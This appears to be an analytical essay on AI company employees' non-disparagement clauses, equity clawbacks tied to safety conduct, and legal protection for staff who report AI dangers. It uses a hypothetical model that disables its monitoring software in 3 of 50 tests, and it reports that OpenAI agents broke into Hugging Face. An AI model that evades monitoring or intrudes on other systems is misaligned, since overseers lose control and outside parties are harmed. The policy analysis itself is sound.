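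The idea comes from the warrant canary, a statement on a company's website that it has never received a secret government order for customer data. If the company receives one, it deletes the statement, and readers who notice can infer why. OpenAI's former staff hadn't published any such statement in advance, so the list had to rely on people who were free to speak coming forward.

The list helped draw attention to possible conflicts of interest. Several people on it had moved to jobs in AI policy or safety testing, including at the American and British governments' AI safety institutes. A government official who evaluates OpenAI's models should not be under a secret duty to avoid criticising the company.

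The list was weak evidence about any particular person. The post listed at least nine people in such jobs but later removed four of them, because three had never signed and the fourth had recently been released. Silence was weak evidence too. If OpenAI released a majority of 500 people, at least 250 were free to criticise it, yet only five had announced this when the post appeared about a week later. Some may have thought that the secrecy term still applied, and others may have been busy or had nothing to say.

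Commenters also disagreed about how much the clause mattered for officials and evaluators. One argued that they already avoid criticising individual companies in public, so as not to seem partisan. Another replied that a hidden personal reason to stay silent is a serious problem on the rare occasions when they do need to speak. The second view is more convincing, since those are the cases the public most needs to hear about.

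Removing non-disparagement clauses won't by itself get former employees to speak openly. The former employee at METR thought confidentiality agreements were a bigger obstacle, because they already cover anything a person saw inside the company. On that view, a non-disparagement clause adds something only when the criticism rests on public information. AI companies can also apply informal pressure, by losing interest in working with a critic's research group or making life harder for the critic's friends who still work at the company. One suggestion was for a company to mark its most important promises, such as a promise to pause at some danger threshold, and let employees anonymously attach corrections that the public can read, which would avoid some of these pressures while people were still employed.

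### Why employers want these clauses

Employers have some good reasons for non-disparagement clauses, mostly to do with dismissals. A dismissed employee may not know the whole reason she lost her job, and the company may be unable to tell her without revealing private information about a colleague. If she then criticizes the company in public, it can't easily respond without risking a lawsuit. A severance agreement helps both sides avoid a dispute, and keeping the amount secret stops the next person from demanding the same deal. The standard severance letters that founders download often include both non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses.

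These reasons justify much less than OpenAI asked for. They don't apply to a researcher who resigns on good terms. Severance is a new payment for a new promise, while vested equity is pay for work she has already done. A company can keep the amount of severance confidential without hiding that the agreement restricts criticism. Its confidentiality agreements already protect technical secrets, and it can sue for defamation over damaging lies, so it doesn't need a non-disparagement clause for either.

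That leaves a fairly narrow case for a clause that covers personal disputes over a dismissal, lasts a year or two and excludes criticism of how the company builds or sells its technology. Such a clause would still need careful wording, because a researcher dismissed after objecting to a skipped safety test has both a personal dispute and a safety concern.

### How the clauses do on the four tests

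These clauses apply to former employees wherever they work next, and OpenAI's and DeepMind's applied for life. But they restrict what former employees say and don't require anyone to act safely. Under OpenAI's old agreement, a researcher could have lost her equity for publishing an article that used public information to argue that OpenAI tested its models too little. She could not have lost it for skipping every test at her next job.

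The clauses on criticism concern the company's reputation, not safety or competition. Normally only the company can enforce them, though the employee can too if the agreement is mutual. A real safety duty is weaker if the company can waive it, but for these clauses a waiver was the remedy. OpenAI and Google offered one only after their terms became public.

The clauses' worst failing is that they limit people's freedom to warn of danger. A company that adopts a safety framework asks the public to trust that it will keep its promises, and former employees are among the few people who can say whether it did. OpenAI could hold hundreds of people to a promise for life, and it used that power to protect itself from their criticism.

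## Could equity be made to carry a safety obligation?

An AI company could probably use equity to penalise an employee who faked a safety test before she left. Using it to control how she works afterwards would be much harder. California courts generally won't let a company take pay from someone for joining a rival, and a rich rival can reimburse her for what she loses.

### One grant over four years

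Suppose a researcher joins an AI company and receives 4,800 restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares later. Each is worth $500, so the grant is worth $2.4 million. (All the numbers are invented.) A quarter of the units vest after a year, then 100 vest each month.

| Time since she joined | Vested units | Unvested units |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 0 | 4,800 |
| 12 months | 1,200 | 3,600 |
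| 30 months | 3,000 | 1,800 |
| 48 months | 4,800 | 0 |

If she resigns after 30 months, she forfeits the 1,800 unvested units, worth $900,000 at the original price. Such forfeiture is routine. It gives her a reason to stay, but she loses the same amount whether she joins a careless startup, a careful rival or a government testing institute. After four years she has nothing left to forfeit unless the company has given her new grants.

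In a clawback, the company would demand back the shares from the 3,000 units that have already vested, or the money she made by selling them, because of something she did. This is harder to enforce than forfeiture, since she may have spent the money and will already have paid tax on it.

Many employees instead hold stock options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Vested options usually expire if a former employee doesn't use them within a set period, often 90 days, so someone who leaves can lose them too.

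### What California lets a company take back

California's Labor Code forbids employers from taking back wages they have paid, and the state's courts have treated restricted stock as wages. But a company can set conditions an employee must meet to earn the stock. In *Schachter v. Citigroup* (2009), the California Supreme Court let Citigroup keep the unvested shares of a broker who had resigned, because he hadn't stayed long enough to earn them.

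In California, a company can't make equity conditional on a former employee staying away from competitors. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley* (1965), the California Supreme Court struck down a term that ended a retired employee's pension if he went to work for a rival. The court treated the loss of the pension as a restraint on his work, which the state's ban on non-competes makes void. A term that cancelled a researcher's shares if she trained large models at a company without a safety framework would probably fail for the same reason.

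A term about an employee's conduct before she left is more promising, because it doesn't restrict where she works next. The company would do better to delay vesting than to rely on a clawback. For example, the last part of her shares could vest only if nobody finds within three years that she falsified a test. If somebody does, the company withholds shares she hasn't yet earned, so it isn't taking back wages. No California court seems to have ruled on such a term for AI safety, and a judge might still object to such a long delay.

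### Delaware's approach

Delaware courts are much more willing to enforce forfeiture clauses. The Delaware Supreme Court's *Cantor Fitzgerald, L.P. v. Ainslie* (2024) concerned six partners who left the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald in 2010 and 2011 and joined competitors within a year. Their partnership agreement spread part of their pay over the four years after they left, and let the firm keep any instalment that fell due after a partner had started to compete. The firm withheld between just under $100,000 and more than $5 million from each of them.

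A lower court had judged the term by the same reasonableness test as a non-compete and found it too broad. It ordered the firm to pay $12.5 million, including interest, according to the law firm Proskauer's summary, *Delaware Supreme Court Validates Forfeiture for Competition Provision*. The Supreme Court reversed, reasoning that a non-compete takes away someone's livelihood, while this term left the partners free to compete if they gave up a conditional benefit. The partners had also gained from the same term when earlier partners left. Delaware courts should therefore enforce such terms unless there is unconscionability, bad faith or some other extraordinary circumstance. Baldocchi, Gage and colleagues (2024) call this the "employee-choice doctrine" in *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects “Reasonableness” Test for Forfeiture-for-Competition Provisions*.

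Forfeiture can work where a non-compete fails. Cantor Fitzgerald had also sued two of the six in Hong Kong, where they worked, and the court there refused to enforce the non-compete in their employment contracts. The two could take the new jobs, but under the Delaware ruling they could still lose the money.

The partners in *Ainslie* were senior people who had signed a partnership agreement, so it wasn't clear whether the ruling covered ordinary employees. In *LKQ v. Rutledge*, decided in December 2024, the Delaware Supreme Court held that the *Ainslie* ruling wasn't limited to partnerships. Robert Rutledge, a plant manager at the car parts company LKQ, had received restricted stock units that required him to give back the shares or the sale proceeds if he joined a competitor within nine months of leaving. He resigned and joined one within days. The decision extends the doctrine to stock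 that a manager has already received.

Anthropic's incorporation in Delaware doesn't put its San Francisco staff under Delaware employment law. California lets employees reject a contract term that applies another state's law, unless their own lawyer negotiated that term. The exception could matter for star researchers, who are the most likely to have a lawyer. Even then, a California court might refuse to enforce the forfeiture because, under state law, California's ban on non-competes applies wherever the parties signed the contract.

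### How finance recovers pay

Financial regulators have already tied pay to conduct and results, and some of their rules apply to people who have left.

| | Sarbanes-Oxley Act (US, 2002) | Stock exchange rules (US, 2023) | Bank pay rules (Britain, 2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose pay? | Chief executive and chief financial officer | Executive officers of listed companies | Senior bankers and others who take large risks |
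| Trigger | The company corrects its accounts because of misconduct | The company corrects its accounts, whoever was at fault | Misbehaviour, material error or a serious failure of risk management |
| Who decides? | The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which must sue | The company, which must recover the excess pay with few exceptions | The bank, under its regulators' supervision |
| How far back? | Pay from the 12 months after the faulty accounts | Three financial years | At least seven years from the award, or ten for some senior managers under investigation |
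| Are leavers covered? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These powers have seldom produced large recoveries. The SEC took until 2009 to use the Sarbanes-Oxley rule against an executive it hadn't accused of wrongdoing, Maynard Jenkins, the former head of the retailer CSK Auto. He agreed in 2011 to return $2.8 million. The 2023 rules are stricter, but they apply only to pay that depends on financial results or the share price, and many accounting corrections don't change anyone's bonus. British banks seem to prefer cancelling unpaid bonuses to recovering paid ones.

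Companies have taken larger sums under their own policies. In April 2017 Wells Fargo's board cancelled or recovered about $75 million from its former chief executive and its former head of retail banking, after employees opened accounts that customers hadn't asked for. The board acted only after a public scandal, which suggests that a company may not use its clawback when outsiders don't know about the misconduct.

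Barclays cut the bonus of its chief executive, Jes Staley, by £500,000 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous whistleblower letter. An AI company could likewise tie managers' pay to how they treat staff who raise safety concerns.

All these rules penalise only what someone did at the company that paid them, so a banker who takes reckless risks at her next bank doesn't lose her old bonus for it.

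### A safety version

An AI company could borrow the finance model by holding back a fifth of each employee's shares until three years after she leaves. The contract would contain these terms:

- **Breach.** She loses the shares only if, while employed, she knowingly falsified or hid a safety test result, disabled a required safeguard without permission or helped someone steal model weights. An honest mistake doesn't count.
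- **Decision.** An outside arbitrator hears the case. The company has to prove the breach, and she can see the evidence and reply.
- **Time limit.** The company must bring a claim within three years of her departure, after which she receives the shares automatically.
- **Warnings.** Reporting a danger to a regulator, or criticising the company without revealing secrets, can never count as a breach.
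- **Proceeds.** Forfeited shares go to a charity that the company doesn't control, so it can't profit from accusing her.

The contract should also specify who can waive a claim, because the company might want to spare a favoured executive. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust is an obvious candidate. Anthropic describes its trustees as financially disinterested, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, lists a former Federal Reserve chairman and a Harvard physicist among them. But the trust elects most of the board, so it isn't fully independent of the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the share structure as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust. The trust could approve or block waivers, while the arbitrator decides whether there was a breach.

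In a jurisdiction that follows Delaware's approach, the company could add a duty that applies after an employee leaves, such as not training very large models for a company without a safety framework. Enforcing it would require finding out what she was doing at the new company, which has no duty to give the arbitrator access.

### When would the threat work?

A threat to take her shares deters the researcher if:

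$$p\,(S - B) > G$$

Here *p* is the chance that she loses the shares, *S* is their value, *B* is how much of the loss somebody else would repay, and *G* is what she gains by doing the forbidden thing. The numbers below are invented. The first three cases assume a court would enforce a duty that applies after she leaves.

| Case | *S* | *p* | *B* | Expected loss | *G* | Deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
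| Joins a careless startup | $4 million | 10% | $0 | $400,000 | $1 million | No |
| Same, with stronger enforcement | $4 million | 50% | $0 | $2 million | $1 million | Yes |
| Same, but the startup repays most of the loss | $4 million | 50% | $3 million | $500,000 | $1 million | No |
| Hides a failed test to meet a launch date | $4 million | 10% | $0 | $400,000 | $200,000 | Yes |

The startup can afford to repay her. Hiring 20 such researchers and repaying each of them $3 million for lost shares would cost $60 million, or 5% of the $1.2 billion that Discovery Loop raised. The old company could hold back more equity, but a rival that badly wants her can raise its offer too.

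A duty about past conduct avoids much of this problem. Few employers would promise to compensate an employee for falsifying a test, and she usually gains less from doing so than from taking a new job. Detection is the hard part, because *p* will be close to zero if nobody checks old test results.

British bank regulators tried to stop new employers from cancelling out penalties for misconduct. Under rules that took effect in 2017, a bank that compensated a new hire for a lost bonus had to be able to reduce or recover that payment if her former bank found misconduct. A similar rule for AI would need legislation, since one company can't impose terms on another company's job offers. It might also have to cover startups that current AI laws exempt.

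### Who controls the trigger?

Cantor Fitzgerald's agreement shows how much power a company can give itself. For the first two years, its managing partner could decide in its "sole and absolute discretion" whether a former partner had broken the rules, as long as it acted in good faith. The rules also banned disparaging comments about the firm to the media, so a former partner could lose years of deferred pay for criticising the firm.

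An AI company could use a safety clause the same way, by claiming that a researcher who told a journalist about a weakness in its safeguards had endangered the public. Even the narrower contract above could frighten critics. A researcher who kept copies of a risk report for a regulator might worry that the company would accuse her of taking secret files, and she might wait three years to learn whether she would get her shares. As with OpenAI's old exit agreements, the threat alone could keep her quiet.

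It would be sensible to attach safety obligations to executives' equity first. Executives decide whether to skip a test or release a model early, and they can afford lawyers. A junior engineer has less power to cause harm, and holding back her pay would do more to discourage her from warning about a risk.

### Equity also rewards speed

The rest of an employee's equity may give her a reason to put speed ahead of safety. Suppose she owns $40 million of shares and expects an early release to raise their price by 5%, a gain of $2 million. If the safety clause covered a fifth of her shares, or $8 million, it would deter her from hiding a failed test so that the release could go ahead only if she thought her chance of losing those shares was above 25%. The company may do more for safety by changing what she gains from an early release than by adding a penalty.

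A company could give employees pay that keeps its value during a pause, as a commenter on the 2023 LessWrong post about staff incentives proposed. The simplest version is cash. A company that prefers to pay in shares could promise to make up any fall in the value of shares that vest during a pause. If 400 researchers each had $1 million of shares vesting over a one-year pause and the price fell by 30%, the promise would cost $120 million. The company would have to set that money aside in advance, because a pause would also reduce its income.

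This design is more likely than forfeiture to survive in California, since it gives money to people who stay and doesn't punish those who leave. It weakens one reason to leave, though it doesn't impose a duty on employees who do. Staff could abuse it by calling for a pause to protect themselves from a falling share price, so the payment should depend on an outside finding that the company has reached a published danger threshold.

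A company can also issue pay that loses value after a safety failure. For more than a decade, the Swiss bank UBS has paid part of its senior staff's bonuses in notional bonds that become worthless if the bank's capital falls too low. An AI company could issue similar bonds that pay a fixed amount whether the company grows or pauses, but nothing after a serious accident. Employees would then have less reason to rush but more reason to hide an accident, so the company would need an outside investigator and full protection for anyone who reported an accident.

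### What Anthropic's listing changes

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Cameron (2026), in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*, reports that staff held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and over 1.1 billion other equity awards. Together, these were worth nearly $250 billion at the offer price of $83. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth over…*, put the average stake at more than $40 million. That average is misleading, though, because Cameron cites an estimate that at most 2,800 of about 5,300 employees hold more than $10 million. International Business Times' *Anthropic's IPO Creates About 5,100 Paper Millionaires* (2026) puts the number with more than $100 million at around 400.

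Staff can't sell all their shares at once because most existing shares are covered by a lock-up, an agreement not to sell for a set period after a listing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that directors and officers other than the founders, along with current and former employees and consultants, could sell up to 10% of the group's locked-up holdings from the first trading day. In the final prospectus, that came to 315 million shares, or about $26 billion at the offer price, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026). More shares, including those held by other investors, become available for sale on December 15, on three dates in January and February, and after later earnings reports.

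The lock-up delays sales by current and former employees but does not cancel their shares. Once it ends, former employees can sell vested shares on the stock exchange without waiting for Anthropic to arrange a sale. The listing therefore makes it safer to criticise Anthropic, because the company can no longer punish critics by excluding them from the sales it arranges.

Going public also makes it easier for employees to leave. Palazzolo raised the question in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* on the day of the listing, and it is too early to answer. Unvested equity will keep some people, but a rival can now look up exactly how much that equity is worth and what it would have to offer to replace it. A researcher who has sold $20 million of shares will also worry less about losing another $4 million under a safety clause, though she can also afford to resign on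 principle.

Anthropic's staff would now see an immediate paper loss of roughly $24 billion if news of a pause cut the company's share price by 10%. According to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic doesn't intend to slow down alone, so staff may not expect that loss soon.

Before its listing, Anthropic was considering making all employees sell shares through trading plans that fix the dates in advance, according to The Standard's *Anthropic mulls mandatory employee stock trading plans after IPO The Information reports*. The plans were meant to avoid insider trading, but they would also make it harder for an employee who had just seen an alarming test result to sell before the public heard about it.

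As a Nasdaq company, Anthropic must have a policy for recovering executives' incentive pay after an accounting correction. That rule doesn't cover a falsified safety test or the pay of ordinary researchers. Anthropic could extend its policy to both, within the limits of California law.

Anthropic already takes one kind of stock from people who join a competitor. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found this term in the contracts filed with the prospectus. It applies to Class E shares, which have no economic value but let employees other than the founders vote on a few matters. A researcher who leaves for a rival therefore loses that vote but no money. The term makes sense as a way to keep a competitor's staff out of Anthropic's decisions.

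## What may former employees disclose about danger, and to whom?

A former employee of an American AI company can generally report a suspected violation of law to the government, whatever her contract says. She has much less protection for reporting something dangerous but legal, and almost none if she takes it to an outside evaluator or a journalist. British and EU law cover former employees more clearly and sometimes let them disclose publicly.

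Suppose a researcher in San Francisco tested whether her company's new model would switch off the software that monitors it, and the model did so in 3 of 50 runs. Her managers left the result out of everything they published and released the model anyway. She has since resigned and wants to tell somebody about the result.

### Did the company really break no law?

California probably didn't require the company to report the result. Developers must tell the state about "critical safety incidents", which Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines to include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring. But the definition excludes behaviour that appears in "an evaluation designed to elicit" it, and her test was such an evaluation.

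The omission would probably have violated SB 53, California's law on large developers' safety frameworks, if the company's framework had promised to publish such results or if the company had announced that its models had never evaded monitoring. She would then be in a much stronger position, because California protects any employee who reports a violation of SB 53 to the government, whatever her job, as *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis from the legal research institute LawAI, explains.

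She should therefore talk first to a lawyer, who can compare the test result with the company's promises and statements. The lawyer may find no violation.

### California's protection for safety staff

SB 53 bars frontier developers from making or enforcing contracts that stop a "covered employee" from reporting certain dangers, and from retaliating against her for reporting them. Under the text in Counsel Stack (2025), she needs reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has broken the act or that a catastrophic risk from its activities puts public health or safety in "specific and substantial danger". She can report a catastrophic risk even if the developer has broken no law, so this is the most promising American rule for her.

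The act defines catastrophic risk narrowly. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight;
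- evade the control of its developer or user.

Her result fits the last of these, but she would have to explain how a model that disables its monitor could hurt that many people. LawAI worries that the threshold will discourage people from disclosing, because nobody can confidently calculate the harm from a new kind of risk.

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could cover much of a company's staff, even everyone in information security, or only a few members of the safety team. The researcher who ran the test probably qualifies, but an engineer who happened to see the result in a shared document might not. In San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, a critic complained that legislators had "winnowed down" the protection to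 certain people in certain parts of a company.

The definition doesn't mention former employees. A court could decide that she lost this protection when she resigned, because she is no longer responsible for any risk at the company. But the company made the contract while she was a covered employee, and a ban on enforcing it would do little good if the ban lapsed on her last day. A judge who cared about the act's purpose would probably protect her, though relying on that would be risky.

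Contractors are worse off because amendments removed them from the bill's whistleblower protections, according to an analysis by a California State Assembly committee. LawAI points out that AI companies often use contractors to test models for weaknesses, so some of the people who find dangerous behaviour can't use the act to report a catastrophic risk.

A covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. If she sues for retaliation, she has to show that her report more likely than not contributed to the company's action against her. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway, a rule that favours employees. LawAI puts the fine for retaliation at up to $10,000 per violation, against $1 million for other breaches of SB 53, so a lawsuit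 for damages is probably the bigger deterrent.

She would have been safer reporting before she resigned, when she was clearly an employee. California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, also forbids a new employer to punish someone for reporting lawbreaking in a former job. New York gives former employees better protection. Section 740 of its Labor Law expressly covers them and many contractors, and it protects reports of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety even when nobody has broken a law. But few of the people who train the largest models work in New York.

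### Federal rules that depend on a violation

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets anyone, including a former employee, disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer without liability under trade secret law. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The same immunity covers disclosing the secret in a court filing made under seal. An employer is supposed to mention this immunity in its confidentiality agreements with employees, and if it doesn't, it can't collect extra damages or legal fees from those employees under the act.

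The immunity protects her if she suspects a violation and turns out to be wrong, but not if she reports the test only because it frightens her. It expressly covers trade secret claims but not claims for breach of contract, though many judges would be reluctant to award damages for a confidential report to the authorities.

SEC Rule 21F-17 is stronger but covers a narrower subject. It forbids anyone from impeding communication with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule covers former employees, and the SEC has applied it to private companies as well as listed ones. A whistleblower can also receive 10% to 30% of the money the SEC collects if the penalties exceed $1 million.

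To use the rule, she would need to connect the hidden test to investors. If the company told them that its models had never evaded monitoring, a safety problem might also be a securities violation. Anthropic's stock market listing in November makes this connection easier for its staff to show, because the company now makes regular public statements to shareholders. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* reports that anonymous OpenAI employees tried this route in 2024. Their complaint alleged that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from going to federal authorities, and five senators then asked the company about its safety commitments.

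Labour law helps a departing researcher even less. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board held that an employer can't offer ordinary employees a severance agreement that requires them to broadly give up their rights under federal labour law. A hospital had asked 11 employees it was laying off to accept sweeping confidentiality and non-disparagement terms. The rights at issue concern pay, working conditions and joint action by employees, and supervisors don't have them. A researcher could probably talk to former colleagues about managers who pressured staff to hide results, but telling the public what a model did in a test is much harder to describe as a labour matter. The board has also reversed itself on severance terms before, and in 2025 its acting general counsel withdrew a memo that had interpreted the decision broadly.

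### British and EU law

Under Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996, a worker can make a protected disclosure about a danger even if no rule has been broken. She must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger, including that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". Former workers and many contractors also qualify. Any contract term is void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure.

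The word "likely" could exclude severe but improbable AI risks. In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), the Employment Appeal Tribunal interpreted it, in a related part of the same section, to mean more probable than not. If other judges apply that reading to danger, a 60% chance that a model injures one person would qualify, while a 3% chance that it kills 10,000 might not. California's definition could cover the 3% chance but would exclude the single injury.

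British law protects a worker most readily when she tells her employer or a lawyer. It also protects her if she tells a "prescribed person", usually a regulator, as long as the matter falls within its remit and she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true. Britain has no regulator for frontier AI, so she would have to persuade an existing body, such as the Health and Safety Executive, that the danger falls within its remit.

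The EU Whistleblower Directive also covers former employees, along with contractors, job applicants, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer for helping. It protects reports of breaches of certain EU laws. Since August 2026, Article 87 of the AI Act has extended that protection to reports of breaches of the act. A report needs reasonable grounds, and it can concern conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule without literally breaking it. Employers can't use contracts to remove these rights.

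EU law might cover a result that California lets the company withhold. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a company that deliberately left a bad result out of its risk assessment would have trouble showing that it had met those requirements. The researcher could report the result from San Francisco through the online tool that the EU's AI Office has run since November 2025. But if her former employer sued her in California, a European ban on retaliation might not help her much.

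| Law | Who is protected? | For what? | To whom? | Can a contract override it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Employees responsible for critical safety risks; former staff unclear; contractors excluded | Catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, colleagues who can investigate | No, for covered employees |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | All employees; reports made after leaving unclear | Suspected violations of law | Government bodies, managers, colleagues who can investigate | No |
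| New York Labor Law 740 | Current and former employees, many contractors | Violations of law, or a substantial and specific public danger | Managers and public bodies, including legislatures | Not expressly, but retaliation is illegal |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Any individual | Suspected violations of law | Government officials and lawyers, in confidence; sealed court filings | Not as to trade secret claims; contract claims unclear |
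| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any individual | Possible securities violations | SEC staff | No |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most employees, but not supervisors | Pay, working conditions and joint action | Colleagues, unions, the labour board and sometimes the public | Not by broad severance terms, under current precedent |
| British Employment Rights Act | Current and former workers, many contractors | Crimes, breaches of legal duty, likely danger and other listed matters | Employer, lawyer or regulator; others under stricter conditions | No |
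| EU Whistleblower Directive | Current and former staff, contractors, applicants, helpers | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act | Employer or authorities; the public under stricter conditions | No |

### Lawmakers, evaluators, new employers and journalists

The researcher might prefer to tell a member of Congress, who can ask questions in public. LawAI warns that SB 53's term "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The trade secret immunity presumably covers disclosures to them, since they are government officials, but the researcher would still need to suspect a violation of law. A subpoena from a congressional committee would remove much of this difficulty, because a private contract doesn't excuse a witness from testifying.

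Without subpoenas, lawmakers depend on what companies choose to tell them. In replies his office published, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called OpenAI's and Anthropic's answers to his questions "insufficient." He complained that neither company had released the logs he asked for, and an insider could tell him which logs matter.

A former employee can also influence lawmakers without revealing anything secret. LaCasse, in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, relays a report that three senators were working on a bipartisan safety bill motivated largely by Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. Coxon's warning about a race between companies didn't depend on a secret test result, but a researcher whose concern is one such result can't make her case without revealing it.

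None of the American laws in the table lists private evaluators as recipients, although an outside evaluator, such as the nonprofit METR, may understand the result better than any official. The company could authorise her to share confidential results with METR while she worked there. That permission normally ends with the job, even if METR is still evaluating the same model and has promised the company confidentiality.

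At a new employer, she can use her general skill but not the secret. She could tell her new manager that any capable model should have to pass a test, before release, of whether it will disable its monitor. She probably couldn't say that her old company's model failed that test in 3 of 50 runs, or describe the training method that she thinks caused the failures. The new company would still learn what to test for, which is most of the safety benefit, though her advice would be less persuasive without the evidence.

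SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, even when the danger is imminent. In the United States, a former employee can generally use public information to criticise the company, unless an enforceable non-disparagement clause prevents it. Giving a journalist a confidential test result would expose the former employee to a lawsuit.

Britain allows more. A worker can go to a journalist if she reasonably believes the information is substantially true, isn't acting for personal gain and acts reasonably in the circumstances. She must also have already told her employer or a regulator, or have good reason to fear retaliation or the destruction of evidence. That last condition doesn't apply if the matter is "exceptionally serious". The EU directive protects public disclosure if the authorities haven't acted in time, usually within three months, or if there is an imminent or obvious danger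 to the public.

### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would fix much of this for people in the United States. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that the bill would protect AI employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if the danger is legal. Federal law has used that standard for government employees for decades. The bill would protect reports made inside or outside the company, and would stop employers from using contracts signed in advance to force retaliation disputes into private arbitration.

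The researcher's 3 runs in 50 would meet this standard more easily than California's. She would still need to explain why the danger was substantial and specific, but wouldn't have to predict more than 50 casualties in a single incident.

Grassley and Senator Chris Coons introduced nearly the same text in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Sayidali and colleagues think this gives it the best chance of a vote. The amendment also covers contractors. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, has whistleblower provisions too. None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026, when Congress was still considering the defence bill.

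### The "Right to Warn" letter and what companies changed

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter to AI companies. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign OpenAI's exit agreement. The group argued that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal.

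They asked companies not to ban criticism about risk or punish it by taking away vested equity, and to give current and former employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. They also asked companies to let people discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets, and not to retaliate against someone who makes confidential information about a risk public after the other routes have failed.

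Companies have made the most progress on non-disparagement clauses, which all three leading laboratories have loosened, and some progress on internal reporting. OpenAI set up a safety hotline for employees in 2024, and CapEdge carried a report that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan asked how the company was following up on calls. SB 53 now requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel. Developers must send monthly updates to the person who made a report and share reports with their officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director the report accuses.

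Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to protecting staff who report breaches of it. Since 2024 the policy has provided for anonymous reports to the Responsible Scaling Officer, with a route to the board for complaints about that officer. Had the researcher worked there, this channel would have helped her if the missing result belonged in one of the company's risk reports, because omitting it could have breached the policy. It would have helped her less if the policy didn't require the test to be reported. The channel is for staff, so a former employee can write to the officer but isn't promised an investigation.

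An internal channel also depends on managers acting on what they hear. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from House Democrats that cites a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees. Months before OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, these employees reportedly told executives that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time. If that account is right, the employees correctly identified a problem and reported it to the right people, but their warning made no difference.

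No leading company appears to have accepted the request about confidential information. This request is the hardest for a company to grant, because the employee would decide for herself when the other routes had failed.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired three safety researchers in autumn 2026, which tested the limits on communicating with people outside the company. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for its independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation and was trying to get several companies to agree to keep models' written reasoning readable so that people can monitor it. Jasmine Wang managed safety programmes.

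The Wall Street Journal broke the news on October 1. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct involving a number of violations, but did not describe them. On October 9 it added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

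Press reports give more detail than OpenAI has. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected a leak of model designs to an outside expert. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that disappearing messages were on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

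The researchers deny leaking anything. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, gave a separate explanation for each of them:

- Korbak was told, he says, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. The letter argues that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing its rules as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood.
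- Balesni says he discussed the cross-company work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting and had asked for its removal. She says she opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

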